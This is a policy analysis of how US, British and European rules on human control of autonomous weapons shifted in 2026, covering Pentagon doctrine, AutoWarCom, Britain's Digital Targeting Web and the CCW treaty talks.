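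The stated reasons for American policy therefore include rivals, along with speed and the progress of American companies. But the competition is over how quickly armies adopt AI, and it would continue even if China and Russia kept a human in the loop for every strike, because most military AI sorts data, plans supplies or finds targets for people to approve.

Later events count against the claim that the memorandum dropped the requirement for human judgment. Five months after the memorandum, a Bloomberg News report carried by NDTV still described "appropriate levels of human judgment" as current policy. The White House was then ordering the Pentagon to update that policy, which implies that it was still in force. Leaving the phrase out of a strategy also doesn't cancel a directive that contains it. When the Pentagon replaced the 2012 directive, the new document cancelled the old one by name.

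The strategy could still weaken the requirement indirectly. GovCIO Media reports that it provides for a board with the power to waive requirements not set by statute, and Directive 3000.09 is department policy. If the board's power extends to weapons reviews, it could exempt a weapon from review without changing the directive's language on human judgment.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, an American AI company. Anthropic's models run on the Pentagon's classified networks, and American forces used them in operations against Iran. The company insisted that AI was not yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon reportedly wanted to use the models without such restrictions.

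Anthropic was asking for more than American policy requires. It wanted a person to make the final decision to use force, which on the ordinary reading means a human in the loop, and Directive 3000.09 deliberately does not require that. The Pentagon could therefore refuse Anthropic's condition without breaking its own rules. But its officials have also insisted that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, so military need is harder to accept as the reason for the refusal. They may have objected mainly to a supplier setting the terms.

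Part of Anthropic's objection is that current software is "not yet reliable enough," and better test results could resolve that. Anthropic also holds that people should make the final decision, and it could keep that view however much the software improved.

Bloomberg's brief account presents the quarrel as a disagreement about reliability and about who decides, and doesn't mention China or Russia. The account is thin evidence of everything officials said, but it doesn't support treating the episode as a response to rivals. The Pentagon later blacklisted the company, and an American appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline that ran beside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon has thus kept its position so far, although a ruling about a supplier doesn't decide how much human control a weapon needs.

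### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on joint targeting, the process by which American forces decide what to attack. It didn't announce the change. The document isn't classified, but the newest edition publicly available online dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text and reported on it in June.

A new chapter on the future describes current practice as a human in the loop, where a person "initiates actions". It envisions a move to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is a human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future warfare, "along with our adversaries' own advances in AI, may require" American forces to adopt completely autonomous systems.

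This sentence comes closer to the adversary argument than anything else in the American documents of 2026, but it leaves out the argument's first claim, since it refers to adversaries' advances in AI and not to any decision by them to give up human control. China could make great advances in early warning and tracking, which a PLA Daily commentary treated as priorities that same month, while Chinese officers still approved every strike. Those advances would still put American forces under pressure. If Chinese software found an American missile launcher in three minutes instead of thirty, the crew would have to move, hide or jam much sooner, but none of these responses requires an American weapon to choose its own targets.

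The sentence is also a forecast. "May require" does not authorise anyone to field such weapons, and the directive's review still applies. But officers learn from doctrine, and a forecast in an official manual makes a future request for these weapons look normal.

The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output "without human oversight". It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines to address them, but doesn't provide any. An appendix on past attempts to automate targeting warns that automation can't replace human thinking, and commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use.

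Rivals were only one of several reasons for the revision. The Joint Staff attributed it to a multi-year process that drew on exercises, war games and an assessment of future threats. The new edition also gives more space to avoiding civilian harm. It appeared a few weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. Bloomberg could not establish whether the document reflected lessons from the war in Iran.

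When Bloomberg asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. On the same day, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, announced a network of AI agents for battle management and targeting that would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision".

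These assurances are probably sincere descriptions of how staffs choose targets today, but they are weak as promises. "Critical operational decisions" could mean approving a campaign or a mission, and the munition would meet that standard. The official also spoke only of what AI does now, while the doctrine's chapter concerns the future. And the claim holds only if it excludes weapons like the Phalanx in automatic mode, which do select and strike targets, perhaps because their older software isn't considered AI. Horowitz had complained a year earlier that senior leaders keep citing a human-in-the-loop requirement that doesn't exist.

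### The presidential memorandum and the missing revision

In early June 2026, Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, Weaver (2026) reported on 8 June in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. The national security memorandum that month also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The announced purpose was faster adoption, but it is less clear how much rivals figured in the order to update the weapons policy.

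Counting from 8 June, the 90 days ended on 6 September. The 2023 directive is still the latest version publicly known. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished a revision without announcing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine.

The request for an update doesn't reveal the direction of change. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions need updating because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. An update of that kind could leave human control where it is. Four parts of a new text would show whether the Pentagon had loosened its limits:

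- **The standard.** Removing "appropriate levels of human judgment" would be the plainest signal, though the phrase is so elastic that keeping it would prove little.
- **The exemptions.** The directive exempts supervised defence against objects. Extending this to attacks on ships or vehicles would let many more weapons avoid the senior review.
- **The signatures.** Letting a service chief approve a weapon would remove officials who have no stake in the programme.
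- **Lost contact.** A rule on what a weapon may do after losing its link would matter more in a jammed war than any general principle.

If the drafters justify such changes by pointing to rivals, the reasons they give will also matter. There is evidence that Russia launches drones that nobody can call off, but the claim that China will not keep humans in control is so far a prediction.

### A command for autonomous warfare

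On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (AutoWarCom) in a speech at the Marine Corps base in Quantico, Virginia. It would join the 11 existing combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations by region or task. The most recent addition was Space Command in 2019.

A four-star officer will lead the Autonomous Warfare Command. Until the Pentagon picks one, Owen West, a former Marine and assistant secretary of defense, and a senior Navy SEAL will run the project. Kommersant reports that the command should be fully working in October 2027. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that each service will also create its own command beneath it.

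Hegseth gave speed and cost as the reasons for the command. "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," he said, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. He argued that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing had spread precise, inexpensive weapons, and that the United States now needed quantity as well as quality. C4ISRNET reported that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep pace with technology. These reasons would make sense for a government that intended to keep a person in the loop for every attack, since an army can be short of remotely piloted drones too.

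The funding is less certain than the announcement suggested. Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drones and defences against them, as part of an attempt to triple its spending on autonomous warfare. That would put the earlier budget at about $25 billion, if the two figures cover the same things. Yeni Şafak's *US defense chief creates four-star Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that Hegseth used his speech to urge Congress to pass a $350 billion package of defence spending. He wanted it passed through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget bills with a simple majority. The command's start-up money depends on a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt in late October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous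 command* (Myers, 2026). Because Hegseth was trying to win votes for a budget, he had reason to make the need sound urgent, whatever he thinks of Beijing.

The authorities given to AutoWarCom could affect human control of autonomous weapons. Hegseth promised it "service-like authorities", which would presumably let it buy and develop weapons as the Army or Navy does. Directive 3000.09 makes the services responsible for submitting autonomous weapons for review and for certifying their operators, but it gives those duties to only one combatant command, Special Operations Command. Unless the revised directive adds AutoWarCom, the organisation most eager to field autonomous weapons would not be required to submit them for review, though the three senior officials would still have to approve each one.

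Two smaller decisions show how the Pentagon is trying to speed up. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that in the summer Hegseth ordered the department to create a single manager for uncrewed weapons and defences against them, who reports directly to its leadership. On 28 September he signed a memorandum on defences against drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish reviewing counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something important has changed, and commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon.

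The memorandum poses little risk to human control because it leaves the rules for using counter-drone weapons unchanged, and those weapons mostly target machines. It is a sensible response to drones that arrive by the hundred, whoever sends them. But ten days would be far too short to review a weapon that searches for and attacks vehicles among civilian traffic, and treating delay itself as a risk could put pressure on reviewers of those weapons too.

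### Congress

A directive binds the Pentagon only as long as its leaders choose, because the secretary can rewrite it and his deputy can waive the review. The public may not find out if they do. A statute would be harder to change, and neither the board described in the January strategy nor a general short of time could waive it.

In July, while Congress was working on defence legislation for 2027, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The rules would become binding only if the full Senate and the House agreed on one text and the president signed it, and provisions often change or disappear before then.

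If Congress legislates, the law's wording will determine whether it protects human control. A law that repeated the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" would stop a future secretary from deleting it but would permit every weapon the directive permits. A law that required the Pentagon to tell Congress whenever it approved or waived a review would address the campaigners' complaint about secrecy without slowing any weapon that deserved approval. The five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants would be stricter and new in American policy. It would also conflict with Horowitz's case for weapons that have to find targets where no radio works.

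### How China and Russia have responded

If American changes were giving rivals a reason to loosen their own control, one might expect Chinese or Russian officials to mention them. In the clearest official response so far, in March 2026, the Chinese defence ministry instead called for human control of weapons. Its spokesman used American conduct to make China look restrained and did not present it as a reason for China to follow.

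Xinhua covered AutoWarCom in a short, neutral report with no comment from a Chinese official, and Kommersant's coverage in Russia was similar. The nearest Russian example is General Gerasimov's question about how to fight "a robotized enemy", which he asked before any of these American decisions.

Officials' silence is weak evidence of what planners in either country are doing. A PLA officer trying to judge whether the United States will keep humans in control can consult a published directive that the US government has ordered rewritten, a doctrine in which completely autonomous systems are expected, and a spokesman's assurance that a person always decides. He can't know how American crews will set their weapons in a war. An American analyst with similar evidence about China would probably advise preparing for the worst, and the PLA officer may well advise his superiors to do the same.

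## British and European policy: what the documents and decisions show

In May 2026 Al Carns, Britain's armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that people should be involved in choosing targets, but that Britain must be able to take them out of the process because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop," as Semafor quoted him. The American documents of 2026 mention rivals' progress in AI but contain no claim that China and Russia will give up human control. France and Germany also face Russia, and both have backed talks on international limits.

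### What British policy already permitted

Britain's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time, or only setting limits on it beforehand. Britain has also said at the UN that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. Computer Weekly quotes both commitments in its coverage of the British Army's targeting software.

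Neither commitment requires a human in the loop. The hypothetical munition that hunts armoured vehicles over 20 square kilometres could satisfy the first, since its commander has limited its area, time and targets. Whether it breaks the second depends on what "fully" means. If setting those limits counts as human involvement, the munition is not fully autonomous, and Britain's promise rules out about as little as China's ban on weapons with all five features. If any weapon that fires without approval is fully autonomous, Britain already operates one, the automatic Phalanx gun, which POST, Parliament's research office for science and technology, lists among the country's air defences. The ministry presumably counts setting limits as human involvement, or makes an unstated exception for defensive weapons.

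In November 2024 the ministry added internal rules called JSP 936. They require project teams to assess an AI system's ethical risks, test it and name the people responsible for it, and riskier projects go to more senior officials. They cover more than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which applies only to weapons. JSP 936 applies to all military AI, including decision-support systems that only propose targets. But it leaves the amount of human control to case-by-case decisions, and ministers can rewrite it without asking Parliament.

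### Carns's version of the adversary argument

The ministry began a review in February 2026. By May, some officials wanted more flexibility because of what drones and AI had done in recent wars, according to a summary of the Financial Times article in the Greek business newspaper Oikonomikos Tachydromos. Carns told the Financial Times that machines might have to choose targets by themselves in exceptional cases. He said this did not contradict government policy and that Britain would keep to strict rules. He added that some British missile systems could already find and attack targets with limited human intervention.

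He is probably right about the policy, because "context-appropriate" can cover a weapon that nobody supervises once it is in flight. The 2022 policy does not require humans to always choose targets, although Semafor described officials as considering whether to lift such a requirement. The practical change would be in what Britain buys and how it trains. To be able to remove the human, the ministry would have to order weapons that work without one and test them that way.

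Carns's reason is weaker than his reading of the policy. When he spoke, Ukrainian specialists had already recovered Russian V2U drones with no radio link, so he had good grounds for saying that Russia would use unsupervised weapons. He had much less evidence about China, which "our adversaries" also covers. "Won't care" is an exaggeration even for Russia, which has spent heavily on fibre-optic cables that keep pilots connected to their drones.

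Even if he were right about both countries, unsupervised Russian drones would justify fast automatic defences, which British policy already allows, more than British drones that choose which lorries to attack. Jamming is a better reason for such drones, and it doesn't depend on how Russia controls its own weapons.

Carns asked for an option but did not propose using it routinely. Readers abroad could easily miss that distinction. On 30 May the Russian state outlet Vesti reported that Britain was considering letting AI decide on strikes by itself. It included Carns's remark that people should be involved, which Semafor's short item left out. Even so, the report would have given a Russian officer who had hoped for British restraint reason to expect less of it.

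### What the government has done since

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister that summer, according to *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against military drones. The defence secretary, John Healey, resigned. Dan Jarvis briefly succeeded him, followed by Wes Streeting.

Streeting has talked mostly about speed and production. Newsroom America's *UK Defence Secretary Wes Streeting Calls for Renewed US-UK Defence Innovation Partnership* (2026) summarises his October speech in Washington, in which he said that a $650 drone can destroy a $4 million tank and that military power now depends on who can innovate fastest and produce at scale. The ministry aims to sign contracts for new platforms two years after the first concept, instead of six. British researchers and companies now have access to data from Avengers Lab, Ukraine's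 military AI platform.

The Ukrainian data may affect human control more than the procurement targets do. Software trained on real footage of Russian vehicles under trees, smoke and netting should make fewer mistakes than software trained on footage of exercises, and Chinese engineers complain that they lack combat data. If the software becomes reliable enough, the case for having a person check each target gets weaker, at least against Russia. The same data would be only of limited use for recognising Chinese equipment.

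On 2 November Streeting went to Berlin to extend a British-German cyber project to military AI. Presse Augsburg's *Deutschland und Großbritannien bauen KI-Forschung beim Militär aus* quotes his newspaper article, in which he promised that the two countries would jointly test, develop and eventually field AI to keep pace with "those who want to harm us" (in translation). cash.ch's *London und Berlin wollen Militär-Zusammenarbeit auf KI ausweiten* reports that he named Russia as the source of much of the sabotage and state-sponsored terrorism in Europe. He used Russia to justify cooperation and spending, but in the quoted passages he did not ask for weapons with less supervision. Such a project could instead produce better cyber defences or maintenance software.

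These steps do not change the 2022 policy. At the UN talks later in November, Britain kept to its earlier position and resisted binding rules.

### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is Britain's plan to link sensors, software and weapons across all its forces, so that a satellite or drone that finds a target can pass it quickly to whichever unit is best placed to strike. POST describes it as a series of connected systems, with the first parts due in 2026. POST compares the web to Ukraine's DELTA, which the Ukrainian government said supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

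The Army's part, Asgard, connects sensors with artillery, tanks, rockets and soldiers, and is meant to make the Army "ten times more lethal", according to Drone Wars UK.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a non-profit newsroom, obtained slides about the web that contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". How much human control this would leave depends on which steps of targeting are autonomous by default.

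| Step | What software would do by default | Effect on human control |
|---|---|---|
| Find, fix and track | Pick vehicles out of drone video and follow them | Small, if somebody checks before the attack |
| Choose a weapon and a time | Assign the strike to a rocket battery | Moderate, since an officer can still refuse |
| Engage | Fire unless somebody objects | Large: a human on the loop at best |
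| Assess the damage | Report the target as destroyed | Small at first, but nobody may notice a mistake |

The phrase alone doesn't show whether the default includes the third row. If it does, the slides describe something that Carns treated as exceptional in May. If it doesn't, they describe very fast staff work, with people still deciding whether to fire. The 2022 policy would apply in both cases, but it would have more effect in the second.

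The ministry uses similar language in its own paper for companies, the *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (UK government, 2026). The paper tells them to "assume automation; prove trust" and to design for "machine-speed operations". It also asks for software that can explain its output, audit trails that nobody can alter, and "policy-as-code", which means writing rules into the software so that it applies them automatically. For example, a rule might block any strike within 300 metres of a school until a named officer approves it.

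That would be a useful safeguard, and faster than having a lawyer check a map, but it would protect only the schools in the database. The audit trail resembles the "glass box" that Altmann and Sauer proposed, but British investigators, not foreign inspectors, would read it.

Having an officer review only the exceptions depends on the software identifying its own doubtful cases. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* cites a CSET estimate that AI could let small army teams make up to 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. One officer approving all of them would have 3.6 seconds for each. If the software passed her only the 50 most doubtful, she would have 72 seconds for each, which is a real improvement. But the software would not flag decisions it got wrong with high confidence, and if 1 per cent of the other 950 were wrong, nine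 or ten mistakes an hour would go through unreviewed. This figure is not a forecast of wrongful strikes, because many tactical decisions have nothing to do with firing.

The web may also arrive late. *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, published by RUSI, a London defence think tank, warns of organisational complexity, procurement and funding problems, and too few measures of whether the programme is working. British forces have been trying to network their sensors and weapons for more than two decades.

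### NATO, France and Germany

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and the reduction of bias. Governability, the most relevant here, calls for "appropriate human-machine interaction" and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A munition without a radio link is hard to reconcile with the second requirement. But NATO leaves each member to apply the principles to its own weapons, and the word "appropriate" leaves the required degree of human involvement open, as it does in British, American and Chinese policy.

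France and Germany have been more specific about what they would ban. In 2022 they and several other European states proposed to prohibit weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. This ban would be broader than China's, but it might not cover the munition either, because an officer in the chain of command launched it.

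Britain split from France and Germany over negotiations. In September 2025, France, Germany and 40 other states, 12 of them NATO members, declared the draft text in Geneva ready to negotiate. Britain did not join them, as Moyes (2025) complained in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*. Moyes campaigns for a treaty, but the states' own working paper supports his account. Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) submitted it on behalf of a group that included France, Germany, Denmark and Finland, and in it the group declared itself "ready to move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW".

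| State | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Did not join the statement | Resisted binding rules |
| France | Ready to negotiate | Wanted a "hybrid document", partly binding |
| Germany | Ready to negotiate | Wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol |
| Belgium | Ready to negotiate | Proposed negotiations on binding rules |

The British, French and German positions in the right-hand column come from Stanciuc (2026), *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, which relays Politico's reporting. The account of Britain's position came from two EU diplomats. France and Germany look less keen in 2026 than in 2025, but the change may be smaller than it seems, because the 2025 paper referred to negotiating "an instrument", which need not be binding. A state could sign that paper in good faith and still prefer a political declaration.

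Support for a binding treaty was wider outside the large military powers. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states that favoured negotiating one, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties (55 per cent). The CCW decides by consensus, so a majority cannot start negotiations if any party objects.

### Rearming against Russia while backing limits

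Fear of Russia does not reliably predict which of these governments support negotiating limits on autonomous weapons. NATO's members agreed in 2025 to raise their spending on defence and security to 5 per cent of national income by 2035, so the 14 that backed negotiations that September were also rearming. Finland, the clearest example, announced in April 2025 that it would leave the mine-ban treaty because of Russia, yet within months it was ready to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons.

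Finland's two decisions are consistent because an agreement on autonomous weapons was still unwritten, and Finland could help shape it to permit what Finnish forces needed. But backing negotiations carries little risk if Russia is sure to block them, which is a reason for caution about the support of all 14.

Germany combines the two policies through industry. According to Streeting, German companies have pledged £800 million to the British defence industry since the two countries signed a defence agreement in 2024. Helsing is investing £350 million in AI-enabled miniature submarines and a factory in Plymouth, and Stark plans a large drone factory in Wiltshire. These investments are in uncrewed weapons and the software that runs them. A company can sell the same drone with or without a mandatory approval step, and will build whichever version its customers order.

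Britain has the clearest case of a European minister citing adversaries' conduct as a reason for less human control. It is harder to say how many others agree with him, since Semafor reported that other NATO countries were debating looser limits but did not name them. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, Jeroen van der Vlugt, a senior Dutch IT official, called the rule that a human must trigger a weapon outdated, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. An official may hold that view because of jamming, missile defence or the volume of data, and not because of Russia's conduct. Germany was one of 35 states that signed the summit's recommendations, including that governments document decisions so that people can trace who was accountable.

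### Allies under different rules

European armies expect to fight beside each other and, usually, beside Americans. In its new targeting doctrine, described in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon expects to move to a human on the loop, and some allies may not do the same.

Suppose a German drone finds a column of vehicles, British software identifies them as enemy armour, and an American battery is ready to fire. The battery's software gives its supervisor 20 seconds to stop the strike, but German rules require an officer to confirm any target that comes from a German sensor, which takes a minute. Germany can withhold the data, approve a category of targets in advance, or accept that the battery will fire before the German officer has finished checking the target. Withholding the data would slow the alliance down, and either of the other options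 would leave the German rule with little practical effect.

Allies have handled similar differences before. In coalition air campaigns, governments have posted officers who could refuse a mission on national grounds. The treaty banning cluster munitions, which Britain has joined and the United States has not, lets members fight alongside states that still use these weapons. However, a member may not ask for them to be used when the choice of munition is the member's alone. Both arrangements depend on someone knowing, before the attack, which country's weapon will do what. But with linked software, a single strike may combine one country's detection, another's identification and a third's missile within a few seconds.

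Separating forces by area is simpler. A commander could confine unsupervised munitions to ground where no allied troops or vehicles will be, and let allies with stricter rules fight elsewhere. This also reduces the risk that a drone attacks a friendly vehicle its software was not trained to recognize. Separation works less well when the front moves or weapons stray. In May 2026 two Ukrainian drones hit an oil facility in Latvia, a NATO member, by mistake. Western officials told the Financial Times that Russian electronic warfare might have caused the drones to select the wrong target, though this was only one possible explanation.

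Britain and Germany want to test and field AI together, starting work in 2027, according to Euronews' *UK and Germany to jointly develop military AI* (2026). If they build targeting software, their engineers will need an agreed setting for what it does when no operator responds. The two governments, which differ in Geneva, would then have to settle the matter at the design stage, in a technical specification, possibly with less public debate.

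Pressure to loosen human control can therefore come from an ally as well as an enemy. If a British officer's approval step delays an American battery, the Americans will complain on the first day of an exercise, whatever China and Russia do with their own weapons.

### Law, accountability and the officials' answer

Critics of these plans worry more that people will approve attacks out of habit than that robots will act without orders. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, warned in November 2026 that human control may become a formality when soldiers defer to machines they consider more accurate than themselves. Digi24's *Consiliul Europei cere „dezarmarea” inteligenței artificiale* also reports his concern that operators may have no time to verify a target or judge whether an attack is lawful. He wants a binding treaty. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international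 law at Utrecht University, told the Financial Times that taking people out of targeting would put considerable pressure on existing legal frameworks. The Queen Mary article also objects on moral grounds, arguing that fast targeting software erodes soldiers' restraint.

Some evidence supports the worry about deference. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes a Bloomberg report in which officials said some staff at Central Command had relied too much on the AI in Maven, their targeting system. Central Command is the American headquarters responsible for the strike on the school in Minab, but the report does not establish that this reliance caused the strike. Palantir, the company behind Maven, has since added software that re-examines the intelligence for reasons to reject a target, including signs that human reviewers may have missed. This may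 well prevent some mistakes, but staff could trust the new software too much as well.

The gap in the law on responsibility is narrower than critics sometimes suggest. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether a gunner or a program picked the target. Individual guilt is harder to establish. If software mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier, the commander did not intend to kill civilians, and a court would have to ask whether she should have known the risk. That depends on what she had learned from the weapon's tests, so the person most at fault may be whoever approved the weapon years earlier.

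British officials reply that existing law already governs these weapons and that the ministry's rules name the people responsible for them. When a House of Lords committee urged the government to "proceed with caution", the government answered, according to Computer Weekly's summary, that caution was already part of its approach. JSP 936 partly supports that answer, because it requires assessments and named officials in advance.

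It is less convincing about what happens after a strike. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, criticises the ministry for failing to record civilian harm. This matters more as software takes over more of the targeting. Even 300 strikes in a row without a civilian casualty would show only that the error rate is probably below 1 per cent, and only if somebody had checked all 300. Without those checks, neither Carns nor his critics can tell whether human approval prevents mistakes or only delays strikes.
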